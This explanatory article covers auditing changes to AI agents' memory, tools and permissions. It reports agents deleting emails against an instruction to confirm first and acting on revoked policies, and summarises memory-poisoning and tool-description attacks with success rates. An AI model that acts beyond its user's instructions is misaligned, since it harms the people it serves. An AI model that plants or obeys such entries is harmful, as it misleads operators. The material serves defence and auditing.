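# Silent changes to the memory and tools of deployed AI agents, and how to audit them

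## What an agent's state consists of and when a change to it is silent

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up an order or sending a payment, and ordinary program code carries them out. Companies use agents in customer service, programming and office work, often for months at a time. During that time, the text and rules around the model can change, as when someone edits a stored memory, a supplier rewords a tool's description, or an administrator loosens a spending rule. The agent then behaves differently even though nobody has retrained the model. Auditing an agent's state means recording these changes in enough detail that a person can later establish what text and rules the agent was using when it acted, and who put them there.

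Agent state is everything stored outside the model's weights (the numbers set during training) that shapes what the agent does next: memories, tool definitions, permissions, instructions and session history. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state across sessions, defines it similarly and also includes task lists, credentials and the conditions that trigger an agent to act unprompted. The survey covers more than memory because stored state can do more than inform an answer. For instance, a cached credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse.

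### Where the state sits

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so text from an earlier call has no effect on a later one unless the surrounding code sends it again. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call all the code that runs between model calls the "harness". It assembles the prompt, runs the tool calls, and reads and writes memory. The working context is the text the model receives for one call. An agent seems to remember a customer from last week because the harness found a stored note and put it into the working context.

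Besides the working context, Shah and Kathrotia distinguish three stores. Session history is the full transcript of one run, which the harness keeps outside the prompt. The memory store is the database or set of files whose entries survive from run to run. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files, web pages or a shop's order system. Material often moves between these stores. When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces older parts of the working context with a shorter summary (compaction). It may also extract facts from a session and write them to the memory store, where a background job later merges or rewrites them (consolidation). Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that the messages removed by compaction are recoverable only if the system has stored them somewhere else. Because an agent can alter its own memory and environment, Shah and Kathrotia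 would keep approvals and the audit log in a separate store that the agent cannot access.

In an invented example, an online shop runs an agent that handles refund requests. The agent has two tools, `lookup_order` and `issue_refund`, and a permission that lets it call both, with a limit of $500 per payment. Its memory store contains the entry "Refunds up to $500 need no approval." Some months later the finance manager lowers the limit, and an administrator replaces the entry with "Refunds up to $50 need no approval; pass larger ones to a person." Nobody changes the permission, so the $50 limit exists only as a sentence in memory.

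That sentence has an effect only if the harness retrieves it. A memory store usually holds far more text than fits in a prompt, so the harness often selects entries by similarity. A separate embedding model converts each entry into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that texts on related subjects have vectors pointing in similar directions. The harness converts the customer's request in the same way and computes the cosine of the angle between request *a* and each entry *b*, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). Values near 1 indicate closely related texts. The harness then places the few highest-scoring entries in the working context. The score doesn't measure whether an entry is true, current or authorised. The $500 and $50 sentences would score almost alike against any question about refunds, so if an old copy survives in the store, the harness may well retrieve it. Ding and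 colleagues mention the same hazard with summaries, where one written months ago can override fresh evidence because it is retrieved more strongly.

### Tools, permissions and the Model Context Protocol

A tool, too, reaches the model as text. A tool definition has a name, a description and an input schema, which lists the arguments and their types. Here is the invented refund agent's payment tool in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard by which servers offer tools to agents:

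```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Pay a refund to the customer's original payment method. Look up the order first.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "description": "Amount in US dollars" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The model selects the tool by name and fills in the arguments according to the schema. The description works as an instruction. If the supplier deleted "Look up the order first" from the description, the model's instructions would change even though the payment program had not.

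MCP has three participants. The host is the AI application, which in the example contains the refund agent's harness. A server is a program that offers tools, running on the same machine or at another company. For each server, the host creates a client, which maintains the connection. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host fetches the tools of every connected server and combines them into one registry for the model. To fetch them, the client sends a `tools/list` request and receives an array of definitions like the one above.

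That array can differ from one fetch to the next. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification published in July, allows the set of tools to change over time and to vary with the credentials on the request. It says that a server that has declared support for change notices "SHOULD" send one, which is a recommendation rather than a requirement. The notice contains only a method name, `notifications/tools/list_changed`, so to find out which tool changed and how, the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with a saved copy. The July revision, as announced in Model Context Protocol (2026), also removed the opening handshake and the session, and moved change notices to a stream that clients have to opt into.

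Clients may also keep using an old list. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), each response includes the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat it as fresh. If that number is 300,000 (five minutes) and the supplier changes a definition one minute after the fetch, the model can work from the old text for another four minutes unless a notice arrives. The specification treats the number as a hint, and the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, which documents the Python toolkit, lets the client decide whether to honour it. The definition on the server can therefore differ from the one in the working context, and an auditor needs the one in the working context to explain what the model did.

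A permission is a rule, held outside the model, that sets which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, has deny, ask and allow rules. It checks them in that order and applies the first that matches. Rules can be fine-grained. In an example on slides from UT Austin, the agent may run `git status`, which lists local changes to code, without asking, but needs confirmation for `git push`, which publishes them. The program, not the model, enforces these rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, written instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. In the invented shop, the $500 payment cap lets a $120 refund through, but a $50 cap would have stopped it whatever the agent had retrieved from memory.

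### Who changes the state

Most changes to agent state are routine, and they come from more directions than an operator might expect.

| Who | What they change | In the invented refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Instructions, stored policies, permissions | An administrator replaces $500 with $50 |
| Software vendor | The harness, with its default instructions and compaction rules | An update makes compaction keep less of each conversation |
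| Tool supplier | Tool definitions and the list of tools | The payment company rewords the description of `issue_refund` |
| User | Preferences and facts that the agent saves | A customer asks for refunds as store credit from now on |
| Background consolidation job | Existing memories, by merging and rewriting | The job combines two entries on refunds overnight |
| The agent itself | New memories and summaries | The agent saves a note that one courier often damages parcels |
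| Attacker | Whatever outside text or stolen access can reach | A customer's message contains a false policy, and the agent saves it |

Vendors have good reasons to change a harness. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks prematurely as it neared its context limit, and they added context resets to compensate for this. Claude Opus 4.5 did not stop early, so the resets had become useless. Anthropic's hosted agent service therefore puts the harness behind a stable interface, which lets engineers replace it without disturbing the rest of the system. As a result, the code that assembles a customer's prompts can change without the customer editing anything.

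Permissions can also come from more than one source. Docker's agent software merges two sets of rules at startup, one from the configuration of a particular agent and the other from a user-level file that applies to every agent the user runs. Someone who reviews only the agent's configuration will miss a change in the user-level file.

### When a change is silent

A silent change is a change to an agent's state that takes effect without a record, or without notice to whoever is responsible for the agent. It can happen in three ways.

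- **No record exists.** The administrator in the invented shop types the new policy straight into the database and overwrites the old text. Afterwards the store contains the $50 rule and no sign that there was ever a $500 one.
- **A record exists, but nobody responsible received notice.** The database keeps both versions and the administrator's name. The manager who answers for the agent learns of the edit from a customer's complaint.
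- **A record exists, but it lacks the author, the content or the reason.** The log has a line with a time and the words "memory changed". An audit record is an entry stating what part of the state changed or was used, from what to what, by whom, when and on what authority. A line without these particulars leaves the change as good as unrecorded.

People could reasonably disagree about whether some changes are silent. For example, the invented agent's consolidation job might run overnight, find the $50 policy next to an old session note that quotes the $500 rule, and merge them into "Refunds up to $500 need no approval, though a $50 limit sometimes applies." The store's log gains one line with the entry's identifier, the time and the word "update". This change is silent because nobody can recover from that line the earlier wording, the two entries that were merged, or the model that wrote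 the result, even though the line is accurate and the operator did switch the job on. The same merge would not be silent if the log linked the merged entry to both originals and named the job and the setting that authorised it, and if the manager was told about the change, however bad the resulting sentence. Whether a change is silent depends on what is recorded and who is notified, so a harmless change can be silent too.

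It is harder to say whether a tool supplier's published release is a silent change. The supplier announces a new version with full release notes, but the client loads the new definitions without telling anyone at the shop. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026), a small supplier's design for its own product, shows that this silence can be deliberate. When only the behavioural instructions have changed, the model adopts them by itself and, in the supplier's words, "The user never knows." The user does hear about other changes. The model mentions new tools at a natural pause, and it stops and asks the user to reconnect when a change would break existing calls.

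The change is silent for the shop even though the release is public, and even if the shop authorized it by agreeing to automatic updates. Public release notes don't show which day this particular agent began to use the new text, and with cached lists that day may differ from one client to the next. A notice that reaches only the client program doesn't inform a person either. The same release would not be silent for an operator whose harness records each newly loaded definition and alerts the person in charge.

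### Traces, audit trails and hashes

Many teams say they already log everything, and their logs are usually debugging traces, which are step-by-step accounts of single runs that help an engineer find where a run failed or slowed down. The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe a good one in their notes on the July revision. It starts in the host application, can follow a tool call through the client and the server to whatever the server calls in turn, and can appear as a single tree. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the company's hosted service records every model call, tool call and result in an append-only log, so that an engineer can reconstruct a whole run.

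An audit trail, unlike a trace, is the ordered set of audit records from which an auditor can reconstruct past state and how it was used, including changes made between runs, when there was nothing to trace. Even an excellent trace of the invented agent's $400 refund would show only the $500 policy in the working context and the payment that followed, not who had put the policy there or whether it was in force. Ding and colleagues propose a standard they call "temporal accountability", under which a system should be able to record what information it had, when it had it and why it acted, and to identify and repair state that later proves contaminated. Existing logs seem to fall well short of that. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which researchers replayed existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the checker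 could do little more than flag risky types of action.

Audits often use cryptographic hashes to compare texts. A hash function such as SHA-256 converts a text of practically any length into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same text always gives the same hash. Replacing "$500" with "$50" gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts that share a hash. An auditor who has the hash of the approved policy can therefore hash the current policy and compare the two to learn whether even one character has changed. The hash doesn't show what changed, so the audit trail must also include the old text. An extra space changes the hash as thoroughly as a new refund limit does, which is why engineers put structured data into a standard form before hashing it. The hash of a tool definition covers only the definition, so a supplier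 can rewrite the program behind the tool without changing the hash.

### How much research there is on auditing state

Research has mostly focused on other areas. Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works by the stages of handling state that each mainly addresses, and a work could be assigned to more than one stage.

| Stage | Works | Share of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 269 | 62% |
| Write | 200 | 46% |
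| Audit | 88 | 20% |
| Forget | 66 | 15% |
| Roll back | 27 | 6% |

They call these figures scoping estimates, not a census. They deliberately searched for work on governance, deletion and rollback, which biases the sample toward such work, yet they found little. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery from corrupted state succeeds or what resources it takes. The gap is narrowing, as the share of works that touch on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, mostly since 2025.

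Ding and colleagues also consider the objection that the neglect is rational, because much agent state is disposable and a wrong preference is easier to overwrite than to trace. They accept this for short-lived state, but it is a poor defence for neglecting a stored policy that determines whether money leaves the company.

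## How stale, edited or planted memories produce wrong answers and actions

A refund policy retrieved from memory can reach the model without the details that would show whether it still applies, such as who stated it and whether anyone has since withdrawn it.

Suppose the invented shop's memory store keeps old versions of its entries. When the administrator enters the $50 rule in June, the store marks the $500 rule as revoked and retains it:

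```json
{
  "text": "Refunds up to $500 need no approval.",
  "source": "finance manager",
  "created": "2026-02-03",
  "status": "revoked",
  "revoked_on": "2026-06-15"
}
```

Details can disappear as soon as the harness writes an entry. Many harnesses use a model to extract the facts worth keeping from a message instead of storing it word for word. If the finance manager wrote "Refunds up to $500 need no approval during the February sale", the model may have kept the amount and dropped the time limit. Consolidation can also remove details later, because the model that merges entries rewrites them. In this example, the source, date and status have survived both steps in separate fields.

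Similarity ranking then ignores those fields. Unless the harness filters on status, it copies the text of both entries into the working context and leaves the other fields behind:

```text
Relevant memories:
- Refunds up to $500 need no approval.
- Refunds up to $50 need no approval; pass larger ones to a person.
```

A customer now asks for a $400 refund. Neither line has a date or a status, so nothing shows the model that the shop withdrew the $500 rule in June. If the model follows that rule, it calls `issue_refund`, and the payment goes through because the permission still allows refunds of up to $500.

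### Faithful answers from a corrupted context

The $400 payment follows correctly from a faulty sentence in the agent's working context. "Hallucination" usually means a statement that nothing in the context supports, so the term doesn't fit here. It would fit if the agent told the customer about a $700 limit that appears nowhere in its memory, instructions or tool results.

The difference matters because a common safeguard against hallucination checks whether the sources the agent retrieved support its answer, without checking the sources themselves. It would catch the $700 limit but accept the $400 payment. With both refund rules in the context, it would accept either paying or refusing to pay without approval, even though these decisions contradict each other. If the harness had retrieved only the $500 rule and the agent had still sent the request to a person, the check could reject that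 correct decision because nothing in the context supported it. Comparing the answer with a source outside the agent's memory, such as the finance department's current policy document, would avoid these errors.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* that checking where an entry came from doesn't help either. The finance manager really did write the $500 rule, so the entry passes any test of its origin. The missing test, according to the paper, is whether the entry is still valid when the harness reads it.

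### Revoked policies that keep coming back

Several memory systems revoke a fact by marking it invalid instead of deleting it, which preserves the history an audit needs. Shen and colleagues measured whether the mark stops a system from returning the fact to an agent. They tested five systems: Graphiti, Zep (which runs on Graphiti's engine), mem0, langmem and cognee. They loaded each with an old policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question. An agent received the returned facts and chose between a safe and an unsafe action.

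Eight of the nine scenarios are policy changes, such as withdrawing a rule that let a single reviewer approve a software release. The ninth uses a stored instruction to grant somebody access. Nine models from six vendors each ran every scenario ten times, for a total of 810 trials per memory system configuration.

Graphiti and mem0 returned the revoked policy in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. Agents took the unsafe action in 358 of 810 trials with Graphiti and in 341 of 810 with mem0, together 699 of 1,620, or 43.1%. Shen and colleagues split such a rate into two factors:

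P(unsafe) = P(returned) × P(unsafe | returned)

Here P(returned) was 1, so the 43.1% measures how the models behaved after seeing the revoked policy. A filter that withholds revoked entries at retrieval lowers P(returned) to 0, and agents using it took the unsafe action in 0 of 1,620 trials.

Telling the model to disregard superseded facts worked much less well, leaving the rate at 37.2%. As in the refund example, the memory systems passed on only the text of each policy, so the models had no information about which rule was outdated. The old policy also tended to have more absolute wording, which may be why similarity search ranked it higher. Shen and colleagues also tried checking the agent's chosen action, which reduced the rate to 18.1%. However, they gave the check the revoked texts for comparison, which a deployed check would not have.

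Using a stronger model does not solve the problem. The lowest and highest rates of unsafe action, 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast and 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, both came from cheaper, faster models, while GPT-5.5 chose the unsafe action in 33.3% of its trials. Instructions in the system prompt may matter more. In the five scenarios whose prompt explicitly forbade the unsafe action, agents took it in 12.9% of trials, compared with 81.0% in the other four. But the two groups of scenarios also differ in other ways, and models tend to refuse some of the forbidden actions, such as deleting audit logs, anyway.

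The 43.1% needs some qualification, because mem0 returned revoked policies only when the researchers switched off a filter that is on by default. With the filter on, mem0 withheld the revoked policy every time and no agent took the unsafe action. Graphiti's figure, 44.2%, comes from its default settings. For both systems, the researchers wrote the policies into the store themselves, with the old one already marked as revoked. When they gave Graphiti plain text saying that one policy replaced another, agents took the unsafe action in only 81 of 810 trials (10%), possibly because the stored facts kept some of the wording about the replacement.

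Most policy changes reach an agent as plain text, and the memory systems often failed to record revocations written that way. Mem0, langmem and cognee recorded the revocation in none of the nine scenarios, Graphiti in four and Zep in six. A filter can't withhold an entry that the system never marked as revoked. Zep also doesn't pass the mark on to the application, so developers can't filter on it, and agents using Zep took the unsafe action in 364 of 810 trials. Evaluating a memory product therefore requires separate tests of whether it records revocations and whether its retrieval withholds revoked entries.

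The filter's perfect score also depends on the agent never writing to its own memory. In another experiment on Graphiti, Shen and colleagues took the runs in which an agent had acted on the revoked policy and stored its decision as a new entry. Nobody had revoked that entry, so the filter let it through, and agents that later read the store took the unsafe action in 71.6% to 83.1% of runs. When Graphiti's own extraction processed the decisions, it kept only 12% of these entries, and the rate of unsafe actions with the filter on fell to between 7.5% and 12.8%. The higher figures apply to applications that deliberately log their agents' decisions in the memory those agents read.

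In the invented shop, one wrong $400 refund could leave the note "Approved $400 refund without escalation, per policy", which would support the next wrong refund even after someone had deleted the $500 rule. A second agent that reviews the decision offers little protection if it reads the same memory store. Without any filter, Shen and colleagues' reviewing agent chose the unsafe action in 96.3% of the runs in which the first agent did, even though its question was worded differently and it never saw the first agent's proposal.

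### Claims that gain authority when a model rewrites them

A correct and current claim can still mislead an agent if the stored version permits more than the source did. Suppose a customer tells the invented shop in a message that an employee once promised refunds of up to $500 without approval. The model that extracts memories stores "Refunds up to $500 need no approval." The stored sentence is identical to the one from the finance manager, although the customer had no power to set policy.

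In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call it "authority collapse" when consolidation keeps a claim but drops the limits that its source placed on the claim's use. They count the original extraction of memories from a conversation as consolidation. To measure authority collapse, they built 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task, but in one the user states the claim directly, and in the other it comes only from a source that can't authorise the action, such as a tool result or a suggestion by the assistant. They combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models and had another model judge the stored memories.

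Collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the remaining combination had stored none of the unauthorised claims. On average, collapse affected 17.8% of these claims. This average is low mainly because the models left 74.0% of the claims out of memory altogether. They kept only 8.2% with their limits intact, so about two-thirds of the claims that did reach memory had lost their limits. When Zhan and colleagues forced the models to keep the claim, the share with collapsed authority was 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve speaker, uncertainty and endorsement reduced it to 9.9%.

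They then gave such memories to agents that had to act. When the source was missing, agents carried out the unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases and the matching authorised action in 49.4%, so the models were not distinguishing between the two. Naming the source in the memory's text lowered the unauthorised rate only to 40.5%. Adding a separate label to the same sourceless text, stating what the memory may authorise, lowered it to 5.8%, though GPT-5.4 mini still carried out the unauthorised action in 33.1% of cases.

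In a complete pipeline, where one model wrote the memories and another assigned the labels, unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 to none. Agents completed 140 of 350 legitimate tasks, compared with 139 before. Both totals are low because the needed claim often never reached memory.

Zhan and colleagues adapted their instructions from mem0, Graphiti, Letta and other products but didn't run them. Some of these products store more than text. Graphiti, for example, records a source for every fact, but this can protect an agent only if the harness passes the source on. Their labelling rule treats whatever the user says as authorised, so it would also need changing for the refund agent. In a shop the user is often a customer, and the label has to depend on who the user is as well as on their role in the conversation.

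### Instructions that compaction drops

Compaction can remove a limit in the middle of a task. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that anything the new summary omits no longer reaches the model for the rest of the session.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was prompted by a February 2026 report that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, had deleted emails from the inbox of a director of AI alignment at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. The researchers asked an agent running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

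The summary kept the user's instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. By the researchers' counts, the agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction and in 2 of the 25 that kept it. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Most of the deletions therefore resulted from losing the instruction, but the agent sometimes deleted emails even when the instruction was present.

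Wang and colleagues also ran a larger set of tests, inserting instructions into long conversations, and the summaries retained 17% of them on average. For instructions that programmers had written in GitHub issues, no method retained more than 28.6%. Most of the tested models were open-weight, and results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the instructions in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst. Instructions were more likely to be kept if the conversation was shorter, if they appeared near the end, or if they were explicitly emphasized. The most effective remedy was to have a small model list the user's standing instructions and append the list to every summary, which preserved over 90% of them.

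Teams that judge an agent by whether it finishes its tasks are likely to miss this loss. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that forced compaction barely changed the task scores of models with million-token context windows. In real coding sessions, however, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can still build the right thing and pass the test without those instructions.

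An agent may also break an instruction that is still in its context, because models follow instructions less reliably as a conversation grows. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this from cases where compaction deleted the instruction. An auditor can tell which happened only if the harness saved each summary along with the messages it replaced. If the instruction is missing from the summary, the compaction step needs fixing, but if it's there, a permission enforced outside the model is the better protection.

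### Entries that an attacker plants

Attackers can also deliberately plant harmful entries in an agent's memory, which is called memory poisoning. In early research on this, the attacker could edit the memory store directly. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user could plant entries through conversation alone. The attack, MINJA, placed its entries in memory in 98.2% of attempts and produced the intended wrong reasoning in 76.8%. It requires all of the agent's users to share one memory.

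In later studies, the attacker no longer needs to talk to the agent. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, planted entries through incoming emails that an office assistant processed as part of its job. The five agents they tested stored about 98% of the entries, and about 60% later took effect.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways outside text can get into an agent's memory. The text may contain a request to remember something, or it may resemble the kind of information the agent is instructed to save. Compaction may carry it into a stored summary. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, which then includes whatever the text contributed to the task. The paper derives six classes of attack from these routes and tests them on OpenClaw and on HERMES, an agent from Nous Research. In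 the table, "stored" is the share of attempts that reached memory, and "later effect" is the share of stored entries that influenced a later session.

| Class of planted text | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later effect | HERMES: stored | HERMES: later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open request to remember something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Request tied to a later reply by the user | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
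| Claim repeated until compaction keeps it | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| False statement in the form of ordinary information | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| Invented record of an earlier success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Task that becomes a stored procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the chance that an attempt both reaches memory and later takes effect. For a false statement presented as ordinary information, that chance is about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on HERMES. Both agents ran the same model, so the gap comes from the harness. HERMES saves material more readily and puts its stored memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the agent searches for it. The study is limited by its use of a single model. It is also limited because, for attacks through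 email, Slack and web pages, Dash and colleagues supplied the text directly, labelled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it.

Filters designed to catch malicious instructions in incoming text offered partial protection. Dash and colleagues tested four, and the best detected 84% of the attacks with recognisable signs of manipulation, such as commands, and 42.5% of those without. A false refund policy written in plain business prose has no such signs, so to recognise it a filter would need access to the real policy or to a record of who is allowed to change it.

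### Whether the attack rates hold for agents in use

Most of these attacks were tested on agents with little or nothing in memory. A working agent has months of legitimate entries, which compete with the planted ones for a few places in the prompt. In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues raised this objection in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* and tested it by repeating MINJA on agents that answer questions about health records. The attack was meant to make the agent return one patient's data in place of another's. With an empty memory, it succeeded in 62% of attempts on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama-3.1-8B. With six legitimate entries added, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to 6.67% and 0%.

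The drop is striking for so few entries, but the test covered only one pair of patients and two dated models. The agent also retrieved memories by counting how many characters differ between two texts, which favours entries that mention the same patient number. The Llama agent still accepted nearly all the planted entries. It didn't act on them in these trials, but they stayed in memory, and a differently worded question might retrieve them.

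*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, compares five memory systems over 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. The attacker acts only once, adding text to one tool result. To test a much fuller memory, the researchers loaded roughly 48 sessions of harmless conversation into the agent's memory before 31 of the sequences. The table gives the results for those 31 sequences, counting only tasks after the one in which the attacker's text arrived.

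| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved planted text | Later tasks in which the attack succeeded | Runs with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memora | 44.18% | 5.32% | 45.16% |
| A-MEM | 37.98% | 4.66% | 31.45% |
| Mem0 | 19.38% | 2.58% | 21.77% |
| Graphiti | 5.32% | 1.54% | 12.90% |
| Letta | 7.94% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Every system had lower retrieval and success rates than in the same sequences without the earlier conversations, so the objection is right about the headline rates. But the attack still succeeded on four of the five systems, and small rates per task add up over many tasks. If a planted entry independently took effect in 5% of tasks, the chance of at least one success in 20 tasks would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Memora's 45% is lower because the successes were concentrated in some of the runs. For a refund agent that handles hundreds of requests a week, the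 rate per task understates the risk.

The design of the memory can matter more than its size. Graphiti stored some version of the planted text in all these runs but retrieved it in few later tasks. Yang and colleagues inspected one run from a shorter sequence, in which Graphiti held an exact copy of the text but returned facts that omitted the attacker's instruction. Poisoning also had little effect in *Membrane* (2026), which proposes a safety filter that learns from past attacks. An attacker who planted misleading entries in the filter's memory raised the share of harmful requests that got through only from 2.1% to 2.5%. The filter rarely retrieved those entries, and it presented them to its model as context without authority. However, this memory serves a narrow purpose, and an agent that is supposed to follow stored policies can't treat all of them as background.

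None of this applies to revoked policies. They were originally legitimate entries and concern exactly the subject of the question, so they are less likely to drop out of the results as the memory fills.

### The delay between planting and effect

A planted entry can wait in memory for many sessions until a related request brings it up. Yang and colleagues followed the effect of planted entries through sequences of up to 60 tasks. The attack succeeded less often over time on four of the systems. On Letta, which keeps a core section of memory permanently in the prompt, it succeeded in about 15% of tasks both in the first ten sessions and more than 30 sessions later. These runs did not start with a filled memory. In the other test, a filled memory had completely stopped the attack on Letta.

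Reviewing only the session in which planted text arrives won't reliably reveal the attack. Yang and colleagues also had a model rewrite the planted text to suit each memory system. On Letta, the rewritten text succeeded in 26% of the tasks that delivered it and 46% of later tasks. On Graphiti, the figures were 4% and 9%. In most of the tasks that delivered the text, a reviewer would have seen the agent do its job correctly.

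Planted text can also spread during the delay, because an agent that acts on a planted entry may store a record of what it did. With the rewritten attacks on A-MEM, 63% of the tasks that retrieved planted text retrieved a later copy or rewording of it, with or without the original. Deleting the original entry does not remove these later versions. To find them, an investigator needs a record of which entries came from which, as well as the session where the planted text first appeared. If the invented shop's agent sees few requests above $50, months may pass between the message that plants a false refund policy and the first payment it affects. If the shop deletes its session logs after 30 days, the message will be gone by then.

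## How changed tools and permissions mislead an agent or widen its powers

An agent with correct memory can still do the wrong thing after someone changes its tools or permissions. The change may be to a tool's description, input schema, underlying program or availability, or to the settings file that holds the agent's permissions. Each kind of change affects a different step, from the model's choice of tool to the harness's decision to run the call.

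### Reworded descriptions

When several tools could do a job, the model chooses between them by their names, descriptions and schemas. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how far wording alone can sway this choice. For requests that a single tool could satisfy, they offered the model two copies of that tool. They added a sentence to one copy's description, claiming that the tool was the most effective for the purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then correctly used the edited copy in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. Combining several edits raised the ratio above 11 to 1.

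Adding "This function is maintained" to a tool's description led GPT-4.1 to use the edited copy 4.8 times as often as the original, but made almost no difference to the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Tool order also affected GPT-4.1's choices. When the descriptions were identical, it used the first copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, so the researchers ran every test in both orders to cancel this bias. A server could therefore shift an agent's choices by returning its old definitions in a new order, and checking each definition against its approved copy would not detect the change.

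These models are now old, and competing tools rarely do exactly the same thing, so the ratios may not hold for a current agent. Still, the results suggest that ordinary monitoring can miss such a shift if it tracks only successful calls. GPT-4.1 used at least one of the two copies correctly in 81.0% of cases when the descriptions were identical and in 78.9% when one included the boastful sentence, even though most of the successful calls then went to a different tool.

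Rewording a tool's description can also change how the model uses the tool after choosing it. If someone deletes "Look up the order first" from the description of `issue_refund`, the invented shop's agent may start issuing refunds based only on what the customer says. Each refund would still be a valid call to an approved tool, within the $500 limit.

### Wider input schemas

Suppose the invented shop's supplier adds an optional field to the input schema of `issue_refund`, because some of its other customers want to refund closed accounts:

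```json
"destination": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "Account to credit. Defaults to the original payment method."
}
```

Nobody at the shop has approved refunds to other accounts, but the model can now see that the tool makes them. If a customer writes that an old card has expired and gives a new account number, the model may send the refund there. The shop's permission limits only `amount`, so a $300 refund to a stranger's account goes through.

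The new field also adds text to the model's prompt. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a taxonomy of threats to the protocol, points out that descriptions nested inside a schema can contain any text, and that the model reads it. A reviewer who checks only the tool's main description would miss an instruction placed there.

A narrow schema restricts an agent only if the harness enforces it. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) lists calls to unregistered tools, and calls with arguments that no schema contains, among the most frequently reported failures of tool-using models. If the payment server already accepted `destination` before the supplier documented it, a model that guessed the name could have used it. The harness has to reject any argument outside the approved schema, even one the server would accept.

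### New code behind an unchanged definition

*Experience Rot* (2026) tests agents on changes to what a number means when its range and the tool's definition stay the same. In the invented shop, `lookup_order` might return a damage grade from 1 to 4, with 4 the worst. If the supplier reverses the scale, the agent starts refunding intact parcels and refusing refunds for broken ones. The results still have the right format, so neither the harness nor the model receives an error.

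In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents cope with wrong data. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 270 simulated tools and 400 multi-step tasks. They ran each task without faults and then with four kinds of fault. The faulty tool returned either a visible error, such as "404 not found", or well-formed but wrong data, either on the first call only or on every call. An agent counted as recovering if it retried successfully, switched to another suitable tool, or stopped when no alternative existed. The table shows average recovery rates for nine models whose prompt warned that tools might fail.

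| What the tool returned | On the first call only | On every call |
|---|---|---|
| Visible error | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Wrong data without an error | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when all tools worked but only 6% when one of them returned wrong data on every call. A supplier's code change corresponds to the second case, because trying again returns the same wrong data. Agents did better with the warning, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate from 6% to about 25%.

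Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in completing tasks without faults, but only 4.9 points in recovering from them.

ToolMaze may understate the difficulty, since some of its wrong data is visibly absurd, such as a negative stock count. A reversed damage grade offers no such clue. However, *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports a flaw in ToolMaze's harness. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the harness ran only the first but kept the whole reply, so the model later treated the skipped calls as if they had run. This may have lowered some of the published scores. The flaw could also affect tasks with visible errors, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two rows.

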